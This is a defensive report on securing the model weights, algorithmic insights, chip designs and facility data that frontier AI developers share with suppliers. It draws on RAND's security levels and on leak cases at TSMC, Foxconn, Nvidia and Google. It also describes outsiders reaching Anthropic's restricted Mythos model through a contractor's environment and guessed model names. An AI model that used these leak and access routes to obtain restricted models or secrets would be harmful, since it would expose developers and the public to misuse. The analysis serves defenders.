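# How frontier AI developers can protect sensitive information shared with hardware and infrastructure suppliers

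## What AI developers share with suppliers, and who might want it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies write their own training software but rely on outside firms, called suppliers, for most of the physical work. Suppliers manufacture the chips, assemble the servers, own many of the buildings where the servers run, and send technicians when a machine fails. The subcontractors they hire are also suppliers.

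A supplier needs information to do its job. A chip designer has to know what calculations the chip will perform, and a builder has to know where the power cables go. Some of this information would help a competitor catch up, and some would help a foreign intelligence service steal a model or plan a break-in. The developer has to decide how much to tell each firm, because the security of anything it shares will also depend on that firm's staff and computers.

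### One chip, from specification to data centre

A developer shares information with the longest chain of suppliers when it commissions its own chip. OpenAI did this with Jalapeño, which it unveiled with the American chip company Broadcom on 24 June 2026. Jalapeño is an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, and is designed for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. OpenAI contributed its knowledge of language models. Broadcom supplied the silicon implementation and networking, and the manufacturer Celestica worked on boards, racks and systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *AVGO, CLS Stocks Are Gaining Today*, which also named Microsoft among the partners that will house the chips. Each group of accelerators also needs an ordinary host processor, and OpenAI chose AMD's, as OpenAI's head of hardware explained in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño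 ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts*.

The list was still growing at the end of the year. *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed a chip partnership with Samsung in September. According to a 1 December report that Reuters could not verify, OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips in a building leased from SoftBank-backed SB Energy (CNA, *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips*).

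Work on such a chip starts with co-design, in which the developer and the chip designer exchange plans so that the chip and the models suit each other. The developer has to explain how large the models' calculations are, which number formats they use, how much memory a request occupies and how much data moves between chips. OpenAI and Broadcom said their plan for 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators would let OpenAI embed insights from its model development directly into hardware, according to HackerNoon's *OpenAI Partners With Broadcom to Build 10GW of Custom AI Chips*. This creates a security risk, because a skilled reader of the chip's specification can work backwards towards those insights.

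The specification also has to anticipate future models. OpenAI counts nine months from design to production, while Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory. On either timeline, Broadcom's engineers presumably heard about requirements well before the public saw the models behind them. Shan, Xie and Nanos also found that Jalapeño performs well on several open-source models and isn't over-specialised, which is mildly reassuring because a general design reveals less about any single model than a narrow one would.

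Engineers then use commercial design software to turn the specification into circuits. The software vendor doesn't normally need to see the design, but an engineer who reports a fault in the software may send part of the design with the report. Other firms license out ready-made circuit blocks, such as the block that connects a chip to its memory. These firms need to know the manufacturing process, the speed and the number of connections, and from these they can estimate how fast the finished chip will move data.

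The foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, receives the geometry of every layer at tape-out. It ordinarily needs all of this to make the chip, so it has a more complete picture of the physical chip than any other manufacturer in the chain. It also learns the volume and timing of the order, but it doesn't need to know which model the chip will run. Memory makers learn the amount and speed of the memory on each chip. Packaging firms, which join processor and memory into one component, receive the chips and a map of their connections. Whoever tests the parts also receives test programs, which can reveal debugging modes that the customer documentation leaves out.

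A server assembler like Celestica needs board drawings, power and cooling requirements, and firmware (the low-level software that starts and manages a machine). It needs a program that runs the finished racks hard enough to expose faults. It also needs to know how many racks to ship and where.

The data centre is the first place where a supplier may need the model itself. A landlord who leases out a building must know the electrical load, the cooling, the weight on the floors and who may enter, but need never touch the machines. A cloud company that owns and operates the machines physically controls the hardware that holds the model in memory while it runs. Repair staff open the cabinets, read diagnostic logs and take away failed drives and boards, and are sometimes given temporary passwords to run tests.

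Anthropic shares some suppliers with its rivals. In its public IPO filing, the company said it uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and manages the capacity "as a single, fungible pool" (Mint, *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*). Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, put Anthropic's TPU and GPU contracts at $800 billion. Software that moves work among four kinds of chip needs tuning for each, and when the tuning goes badly, the chipmaker's engineers are the obvious people to ask for help.

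In Google's case, that engineer's employer also trains a competing family of models, Gemini. Google and Broadcom have jointly developed several generations of TPUs, according to TradingPedia's *Broadcom Lines Up $42B in Chip Financing for Anthropic* (2026). Broadcom also works with OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic has signed five-year equipment leases with it worth $161 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner*. OpenAI intends to buy Google's chips, according to an anonymous source quoted by Bloomberg and repeated in Mint. None of this reporting suggests that Broadcom or Google has passed one customer's plans to another. But four rival developers now work with the same chip designer, and an engineer who moves from one customer's project to the next will still know what he learned on the first.

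Developers may not know the whole chain either. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (March 2026) reported that 78% of workshop participants worked for organisations with only limited or partial sight of their own AI supply chain. The survey covered 18 people from 13 organisations, in sectors from finance to logistics, so it is weak evidence about frontier developers, who have more staff and more reason to investigate their supply chains. It does suggest that a company has to work to compile a complete list of who holds what information.

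### What there is to protect

Model weights are the learned numbers that encode a model's abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, treats them as the first asset to guard. They are the product of the computing power, data and research that went into training. A thief could run the model without any of the developer's restrictions, and would need only suitable hardware and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal.

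The size of model weights helps the defender. A frontier model's weights occupy terabytes, and copying two terabytes over a connection of 10 megabits per second takes about 18 days. A developer that keeps the weights on a few servers and restricts outbound connections has a fair chance of noticing a theft in progress.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 20 July 2026), is devoted to these insights. They include improvements to training (a new architecture, a better way of cleaning data), techniques applied after the main training, and methods that make a finished model run faster or answer better. Some insights fill tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit in a sentence or two. The attention mechanism behind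 nearly all of today's language models is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The report found no strong link between an insight's value and how hard it is to steal.

Stolen weights and stolen insights also differ in what a thief can do with them. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are only one model, which will become outdated. An insight can improve every later model the thief trains, provided the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This gives some idea of how valuable a series of good insights can be. The owner can't take back an insight once it leaks, though some lose their value within weeks because others find them independently.

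Workload details describe what the hardware will have to do, including the sizes of calculations, the number formats, the traffic between chips and the typical length of a request. A developer might regard these as engineering data, but an attacker could use them as a summary of its research. For example, if a specification requires very fast arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, the chip designer can infer that the developer has found a way to run its models at that precision without losing much quality. A designer of inference chips would want to ask about this kind of compression, known as quantization, and about methods for routing work among specialised parts of a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count both among the insights worth protecting.

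Chip designs are the code, drawings and layout of the chip. Like model weights, they are large files, but a developer can't keep them in-house because other firms have to build from them. Parts of the design also usually belong to the design partner or a circuit-block vendor. Facility details include floor plans, power and cooling systems, network routes, camera positions and guards' routines. They help someone get into a building or cut off its power. During construction, dozens of firms receive these details, and most hold only a fragment that looks harmless.

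Developers also share credentials, such as passwords, digital keys and entry badges. These are small and can be used immediately, but the developer can cancel them if it learns of the loss in time. Naming conventions, such as project code names, server name patterns and the format of internal email addresses, seem less sensitive, but a stranger who phones the help desk and uses the right code name sounds like a colleague. The experts RAND consulted for its 2026 report rated both this kind of deception and the use of exposed credentials as feasible even for the least capable attackers.

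### The attackers, and the protection each one calls for

RAND's 2024 report draws on interviews with 32 experts. It lists 38 ways to steal model weights and sorts attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. For each class, it defines a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should withstand those operations. The 2026 report keeps both scales.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical operations | Matching security level |
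|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security skills, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks | SL1 can likely stop them |
| OC2 | One broadly capable hacker, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers taking opportunities | SL2 can likely stop most |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders with little money but real access | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 can likely stop them |
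| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Standard operations of leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 can likely stop most |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most |

The classes describe operations, so the same intelligence agency can appear in several rows, depending on how much it wants the target. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations. A developer can also aim for different security levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

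These numbers are calibrated guesses by well-informed people. The 2026 report draws on a workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts, and it warns against using the levels as a compliance checklist. In the 2024 interviews, interviewees disagreed most about the strongest attackers and about attacks other than ordinary hacking, including those through the supply chain. The budgets are best read as orders of magnitude, and they probably overstate what one more operation would cost a state that already has the tools and people in place.

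The table has no row for a supplier's employee. The closest fit is the insider in OC3, who has few resources but doesn't need to break in. However, the developer did not hire the supplier's employee and may not know his name. Both RAND reports concentrate on measures that developers can take themselves, which leaves open what happens when a well-defended developer shares a file with a poorly defended partner. An attacker who wants that file will presumably try the partner first, so the security level of anything several firms hold is that of the least secure firm.

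### Suppliers that leak and suppliers that tamper

A supplier can harm a developer by leaking its information or by delivering goods that have been tampered with. Leaks can happen because an employee sells the information, someone is careless, or hackers break into the supplier's network. The supplier may also tamper with its goods, or let someone else do so, for example by altering firmware or adding a hidden function to a chip. Inspecting the goods can catch some tampering, but it doesn't help with leaks, which leave the goods unchanged. The only tampering considered here is the kind that exposes secrets, such as altering a network device so that it secretly copies traffic to an outsider.

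Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, or methods someone could use to obtain an insight, and separate tampering from leaks. They put tampered equipment under "services and equipment the organization uses" and leaks under "vendors with access to information". Their examples for the vendor entry are cloud providers that hold research code and data, makers of collaboration tools such as Slack and GitHub, security products that can read the codebase, and contractors or consultants with access to technical systems. The examples don't include chip-design partners, foundries, memory makers or server assemblers. Accelerators appear in the equipment entry, as things an adversary might have altered.

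The catalogue is explicitly not exhaustive, so the gap doesn't show that hardware partners are safe. The experts rated hardware supply-chain attacks as much harder for weak attackers than software ones, reasoning that they require physical access, manufacturing relationships or a sustained presence. That reasoning applies to planting a modified chip, but not to copying a workload specification from a chip designer's file server, where a stolen password may be enough. A developer with a custom-chip programme therefore has to apply RAND's general principles, especially dividing knowledge into compartments, to a relationship that the examples don't cover.

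A separate entry, "front operations and ruses", covers suppliers set up to collect information. A well-resourced state might create a consultancy, a parts dealer or an apparent investor so that the target company will share information with it voluntarily. The report links the more elaborate operations to OC4 and OC5.

The most ambitious attempt so far to turn SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, into requirements is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). Its six authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, which started in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. The task force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group's members as a mix of AI-company decision-makers, security researchers, data-centre operators, chip providers and government representatives. They aim to make SL5 an option by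 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could reach it within about six months of deciding to. They are mainly concerned with a developer close to automating its own AI research, when a stolen model would be worth more than ever before.

Despite its name, the document has no official force. It is version 0.1, from March 2026, and its cover reads "Preliminary Draft". It is a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. The acknowledgements include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, but state that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. The draft contains both protections for weights on physically guarded hardware and duties for suppliers. Its summary of hardware supply-chain security starts from the tampering side of the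 problem, the danger of compromised components.

Thiergart and colleagues judge that today's commercial accelerators lack some of the protections SL5 would need, and that such features take years to develop. They therefore advise developers to approach chip vendors while a new design is still at the architecture stage, because it is too late to influence the design after that. Following this advice makes secrecy harder, because a developer will share more of its plans with chip companies, and share them sooner, to get chips that can keep its weights safe.

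## How secrets have leaked from chip, server and defence suppliers

Most of what the public knows about supplier leaks comes from criminal trials and from extortion gangs that post stolen files online. Courts test the evidence, but trials take years and need a defendant the police can reach. Gangs publish within weeks, but they gain from exaggerating. The reliability of the known cases therefore ranges from a final ruling by Taiwan's Supreme Court to claims that nobody outside a gang has confirmed.

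### A marketing employee and his former colleagues

TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry whose customers include Nvidia and Apple, buys machines from the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, including some for etching, which removes material from a silicon wafer to form the circuits. An equipment maker is more likely to win orders if it understands the foundry's next manufacturing process, so its staff have a legitimate reason to ask about it. Chen Li-ming, who worked for Tokyo Electron, asked his friends at TSMC for information about its process.

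Chen had worked at TSMC's Fab 12 in yield engineering, the job of raising the share of chips that work. He then joined the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit. From the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, he repeatedly asked two engineers still at TSMC, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, for confidential technical information, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). Chen met his contacts in restaurants or private homes and had them log in to TSMC's database remotely, according to 快科技's *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026), a Chinese account of the final ruling. Phone photographs of the screen captured more than ten documents. He also asked Chen Wei-chieh, another TSMC employee, for material on chipmaking below 14 nanometres and on the gases, chemicals and equipment involved.

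The Taipei Times (2026) reported that Tokyo Electron allegedly used the material to improve its etching machines and win a bid for TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its most advanced. The judge found that Chen mainly wanted to "improve his personal work performance", according to *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (Chan, 2026). He wasn't working for a foreign state or a rival foundry, and he would probably have passed a background check designed to find spies.

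TSMC noticed irregularities, investigated internally and went to the authorities on 8 July 2025, about two years after the requests began. Prosecutors searched and questioned the suspects later that month and indicted Chen, Wu and Ko in August. They later charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit with failing to supervise Chen. Focus Taiwan described this as the first case against a company under the parts of Taiwan's National Security Act that protect "national core key technologies".

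On 27 April 2026 the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. It fined the Taiwan unit NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), but said it might suspend the fine if the company paid NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. A Tokyo Electron employee who had deleted image files Chen had copied received a suspended sentence for destroying evidence, according to ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case*. Wu and Ko didn't appeal. The Supreme Court rejected the other two defendants' appeals on 30 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

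Tokyo Electron stresses that neither the court nor its own investigation found any organisational involvement. After the first indictments, it said it had found no evidence that the 2-nanometre technology had reached third parties, and TSMC agreed that the secrets had gone no further. But investigators found TSMC's trade secrets still in the supplier's cloud storage. A customer that asks a supplier only whether its data got out may truthfully be told no while its documents remain on the supplier's servers, where a future intruder could find them.

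Remote access made much of this leak possible. If TSMC had allowed its engineers to open these documents only on site, in rooms without phones, Chen's friends would have had to smuggle something out of the building, which is a much bigger favour than logging in remotely. Tokyo Electron also had a chance to stop the leak. Somebody should have asked where a marketing employee got photographs of a customer's screen, and a rule that staff must record the origin of customer data would have forced them to.

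TSMC supplies AI developers, and Tokyo Electron supplies TSMC. The documents in this case concerned TSMC's process rather than any customer's chip, but a similar leak could plausibly happen between a developer and its own supplier. A chip designer bidding for a developer's next accelerator would like to know what the next model will need, and may well have hired one of the developer's former employees. Co-design requires engineers at the two firms to discuss those needs all the time, so an improper question can sound much like a proper one.

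In another TSMC case, still unproven, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a former deputy manager on 20 July 2026 for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents. James (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*, reported that the case links TSMC managers to a Chinese company that analyses semiconductor materials, and that it grew out of an investigation into an alleged espionage network with ties to the Chinese military.

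### Manufacturers that held many customers' files

Many ransomware gangs now copy a company's files before encrypting them, then demand payment to unlock the files and not publish the copies. A contract manufacturer is a good target because it holds the drawings it needs to build servers for many customers.

In May 2026 a gang called Nitrogen claimed to have stolen 8 terabytes of data, more than 11 million files, from Foxconn, the company best known for assembling iPhones. The gang said the files included confidential instructions and drawings from Intel, Apple, Google, Dell and Nvidia, according to CyberScoop. Foxconn confirmed an attack on some of its North American factories. It declined to confirm whether the attackers had stolen customers' data, according to Techzine's *Foxconn attackers alledgedly obtained Apple and Nvidia data*.

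Outsiders therefore had to rely on the samples the gang released. These included product schematics, circuit-board designs and documentation for server platforms, according to CPO Magazine. iDrop News' *Foxconn Confirms Cyberattack* reported that some files appeared to describe network layouts for AMD, Intel and Google projects, with details of server processors and sockets. If the Google files are genuine, the gang obtained technical documents about a frontier developer's hardware by attacking its manufacturer.

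The gang's first samples seemed to contain nothing about Apple's own projects, but later ones held more than 30 confidential Apple documents. iDrop News had been too optimistic in taking the first samples as a sign that the affected site wasn't involved in Apple's assembly work. The documents included schematics of server components from late 2025 and March 2026, and rack specifications and manuals from 2020 to 2023. AppleInsider's *Apple servers schematics stolen in May 2026 Foxconn cyberattack* (2026) judged them genuine from their format and style. AppleInsider knows Apple's documents well, but its judgement is weaker evidence than confirmation from Apple or Foxconn would be.

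The cheapest improvement would have been for customers to ask Foxconn to delete or archive old manuals it no longer used. Foxconn may have needed some of them to service racks already in use, but it's hard to believe that every rack manual from 2020 had to stay on a network that attackers could reach in 2026. Storing each customer's files separately, with different logins, might also have kept the attackers from reaching so many of them in one break-in. A customer with its own list of what it had sent to each factory could have estimated its losses without waiting for the gang's next batch of samples.

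Tata Electronics, an Indian supplier to Apple and Tesla, had a similar experience the following month. A gang called World Leaks posted more than 200,000 files, and after researchers drew attention to them, Tata said on 22 June 2026 that it had detected a "cybersecurity incident", according to Vengattil, Kalra and Shah, in *India's Tata Electronics hit by cyber breach*. The company said it had noticed the incident "a few weeks ago" and that operations were unaffected. It didn't say what data the attackers had taken, according to Security Affairs' *Tata Electronics Confirms Data Breach After 630GB Leak Claim*. The gang also sent Tata a ransom demand, and Apple opened its own investigation, according to Outlook Business' *Tata Electronics confirms ransomware attack*.

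"Operations are unaffected" described the supplier's factories, but its customers wanted to know what had been stolen. *International Threats* (2026), from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, listed engineering documents, manufacturing specifications, emails and system logs among the reported contents. It isn't publicly known whether Tata told Apple and Tesla privately during those weeks. If it didn't, they lost time they could have used to change passwords and warn staff about fraudulent messages. A contractual deadline for telling customers would have given them that time, though it wouldn't have prevented the theft.

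In August 2021 a gang called RansomExx said it had downloaded 112 gigabytes from Gigabyte, a Taiwanese maker of circuit boards and graphics cards. It said many of the files were under non-disclosure agreements with Intel, AMD and the firmware company American Megatrends, and it named an internal code server as one of its sources, according to Wccftech's *GIGABYTE Hacked, Threatened With Dumping Of 112 GB*. As proof, it posted a screenshot about potential security vulnerabilities. Gigabyte isolated the infected servers and notified the police. The agreements did not bind the gang, which used them in its announcement to advertise the files. A chip company has to give board makers firmware documentation, but it can withhold reports of unfixed flaws until the board maker has a part in fixing them.

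Two more recent claims rest on much weaker evidence. One concerns Luxshare, which assembles products for Apple. Around the turn of 2026, a gang said it held drawings and circuit-board data belonging to Apple, Nvidia, LG, Geely and Tesla. Help Net Security's *RansomHub claims alleged breach of Apple partner Luxshare* reports that the outlet couldn't check the files and had no confirmation from the company. heise online's *Finished Luxshare* describes the samples as unspectacular material from a repair project. Reports also disagree about the attacker. TechRadar's *Key Apple, Nvidia, and Tesla supplier sees confidential files allegedly exposed* names RansomHub, while Hackread's *RansomHouse Claims Data Breach at Major Apple Contractor Luxshare* names RansomHouse.

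The other claim would matter more to AI developers if true. On 18 November 2026 a gang called The Gentlemen listed Nvidia as a victim, and the next day it posted what it said were specifications for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip platform. Nvidia said it had found no indication that its own systems were affected, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia confirms it is investigating possible third-party data breach* (2026). On 3 December a second gang, INC Ransom, claimed to have 650 gigabytes of Nvidia files. The gang's list of files includes firmware and debugging material, data-centre expansion plans for several regions, and joint projects with Oracle and Meta, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia hit by hackers*. A Cybernews researcher found references in the screenshots to Ingrasys, one of Nvidia's suppliers.

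Nvidia's denial covers only its own network, so the files could still have been stolen from a partner. They could also be old, and researchers suspect that INC Ransom repackaged The Gentlemen's archive, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly hit by another data breach* (2026). But the list is a plausible inventory of the files that accumulate around a large hardware project. If even part of it is real, a thief could learn where a developer will get its next computing capacity without attacking either the developer or its chip vendor.

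### An aircraft with more than a thousand suppliers

The F-35 fighter is a larger example. Lockheed Martin leads the project, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems are its main partners, and more than a thousand other suppliers in the United States and allied countries make the parts, and each company needs some of the design.

In April 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data about the F-35 fighter's design and electronics. The newspaper's sources, most of them unnamed, said the intruders had entered through weaknesses in the networks of two or three contractors. Investigators couldn't tell exactly what was missing, because the intruders had encrypted the data on its way out. The most sensitive material was on computers with no internet connection, and the intruders apparently didn't reach it. Lockheed Martin said it knew of no loss of classified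 information.

A later, better-documented case involved an aerospace engineering firm with about 50 employees, only one of whom looked after its computers. In July 2016 intruders got in through help-desk software that the firm hadn't updated for a year, and took about 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35, other military aircraft, bombs and Australian naval ships. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, learned of the breach from a partner organisation that November. Its investigators also found services open to the internet with default passwords, such as "admin" for the user "admin". An official of the agency described the case at a conference in Sydney in October 2017 without naming the firm.

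This firm probably wouldn't have met SL1, the lowest of RAND's security levels, yet it held data on some of the West's most closely guarded weapons. The Australian government said none of the data was classified, which is presumably why such a small company could keep it on an ordinary network. The data was still sensitive enough to be under export controls. An hour with a password scanner would have exposed the worst problems before anyone sent the firm a file. Sending less data would also have helped, since a firm that machines one bracket can work from the drawing of that bracket.

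In the 2009 F-35 case, data on disconnected computers seems to have stayed safe even though the contractors' networks were breached. An AI developer can't make every builder and parts maker secure, any more than Lockheed Martin could, but it can choose what information to withhold from them.

### An engineer at Google

Linwei Ding took similar information directly from a frontier developer. He joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware and software in its AI data centres. Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the 2025 indictment described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files covered a range of technology that very few suppliers would see all at once: Google's TPU chips, its GPU systems, a custom networking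 component called SmartNIC, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

Meanwhile Ding was talking to a Chinese start-up about becoming its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. One of Zhisuan's documents mentioned Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. While Ding was in China, an intern used his badge at Google to make it look as if Ding was in the office. According to the indictment, Google discovered the year of uploads only at the end of December 2023, after it learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive.

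Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024, according to Tucker's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024). A new indictment expanded the case in February 2025, and in January 2026 a jury found him guilty of seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers had argued that the documents weren't trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning Google's employee rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). On 20 August 2026 the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially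 overturned* (2026).

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. He also fined Ding $25,000 according to Mint, or $2,500 according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

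No restriction on suppliers would have stopped Ding. Google could have blocked or flagged uploads from work machines to personal cloud accounts, and it could have asked whether one engineer needed files on chips, networking and cluster software at the same time. His sentence was also very different from Chen Li-ming's ten years. The comparison is rough because the law and facts differ, but a developer shouldn't assume that the threat of prison will deter people equally throughout an international supply chain.

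### The routes, and the cases nobody hears about

| Route | Example and legal or factual status | How it came to light | Control most likely to have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poached employee | Chen Li-ming, formerly of TSMC, at Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit: final conviction | TSMC's internal investigation | Supplier staff must record where customer data comes from |
| Insider at the supplier | The TSMC employees who helped Chen: final convictions. Former TSMC deputy manager: indictment only | TSMC's internal investigation; an espionage inquiry | Sensitive documents open only on site, without phones |
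| Ransomware at a manufacturer | Foxconn, Tata, Gigabyte: companies acknowledged attacks, but the full contents are unconfirmed. Luxshare: the gang's claim only | Mostly the gangs' own announcements | Deleting old files; storing each customer's files separately |
| Lower-tier subcontractor | Australian firm working on the F-35: confirmed by an intelligence agency | A tip from a partner organisation | A basic security check before sharing; sending only the drawings needed |
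| The developer's own employee, for contrast | Linwei Ding at Google: convicted of trade-secret theft, appeal pending | News of his start-up, then a search of network records | Blocking or flagging uploads to personal accounts |

One well-documented case proves that a leak route exists. But the number of known cases is weak evidence of how often each route succeeds, because some kinds of leak are far more likely to become public than others.

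Ransomware is probably over-represented in the public record, since a gang that wants a ransom has to announce itself. An intelligence service that copies a workload specification from a chip designer's server has good reason to keep quiet, and the designer may never notice. Even the gangs' lists are incomplete, presumably because victims who pay early don't appear on them. Affiliates of The Gentlemen had claimed just over 320 victims by April 2026, but researchers at the security company Check Point found a server used by one affiliate with data on more than 1,570, according to TechRadar. Some of those may not have been successful thefts. Counts based on announcements can also be too high. If INC Ransom did recycle The Gentlemen's archive, the same Nvidia files would be counted twice.

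Criminal cases are selected in a different way. Haoyang Yu, a former employee of the American chip company Analog Devices, faced 21 federal charges, including one of transferring designs to China. He was convicted only of possessing one stolen chip design, and in 2023 was sentenced to six months in prison. His lawyers argued that companies usually settle similar disputes quickly in civil court and that prosecutors had treated Yu differently because he was born in China. The judge refused to dismiss the case but acknowledged "implicit bias", according to The Lexington Observer's *Lexington residents outraged at sentencing in trade secrets case marred by bias* (2023). The defence had an interest in making the claim about settlements. If the claim is right, the court record overrepresents cases with a suspected link to China and underrepresents those in which an engineer took a design to a nearby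 competitor and the two companies settled privately.

Nearly all the known cases also involve files, because files leave traces. Investigators can count the documents in a cloud account or match a posted schematic to its owner. But an algorithmic insight can leak in a conversation with a supplier's engineer, and if that has already happened, there may be no record for a court or journalist to find.

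## How secrets have leaked from AI developers' contractors and partners

AI developers also share secrets with firms that don't make hardware. They pay contractors to write training data, let researchers and early customers try new models, and buy business software that records what their users do. Hardware suppliers get some of the same access, such as a login for a repair engineer or a model to test on a new chip, and could leak secrets in the same ways.

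### The Mythos incident

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought too good at breaking into computers for general release. It gave access to 11 launch partners and about 40 other organisations so they could fix their software first, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The partners included Amazon, Google, Broadcom and Nvidia, which also supply Anthropic with chips or equipment.

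Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which summarised Bloomberg's account, they belonged to a Discord channel that gathers information about unreleased AI models, and one of them had some access to Anthropic's systems through a job with an Anthropic contractor. The article also says the group guessed where the model was located, using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that produces training data. Tom's Hardware reported that the Mercor data had revealed the name formats of earlier models.

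The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration, which is good evidence that it could use the model. The demonstration couldn't show how the group got in, and for that Bloomberg relied on documents and on one person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. The link to Mercor is the least certain part of the story, because someone who follows unreleased models as a hobby could have learned Anthropic's naming habits elsewhere.

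Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and told CBS News, in *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, that it had detected no breach outside that environment. It didn't publicly confirm the guessed address or the role of the Mercor data. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) raised the possibility that the group had also reached other unreleased models, but this is unconfirmed. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the results of its investigation, so the public account still rests mostly on Bloomberg's April reporting.

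None of these reports describes a theft of weights. The group sent requests to a model running on somebody else's machines and received answers, as a customer would. Anthropic could therefore cut off the group by closing an account, which would not have worked if the group had copied the weights. Access alone was still valuable, since Mythos was restricted because of what a user could do with it. Anthropic was lucky that the group reportedly avoided cybersecurity tasks and asked for simple things such as websites.

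Anthropic may also have been slow to notice the unauthorized users. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reported security experts' criticism that Anthropic hadn't detected the access. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which is consistent with that criticism but doesn't prove it. If Bloomberg's source was right, the access lasted at least two weeks.

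David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also thought China likely already had the model, but offered no evidence beyond how easily this group had got in. His worry about how many people had access is reasonable, but it doesn't fit this case well. The group reportedly got in through a contractor that helped Anthropic with its own work, so halving the list of launch partners would not have kept the group out.

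### Why the name was useful

A developer's convention for naming its models looks harmless because knowing it doesn't give anyone access. Thousands of people know what the names look like, since customers who build software on released models have to include the names in their code. A stranger who guesses an unreleased model's name and sends a request to it should get an error message.

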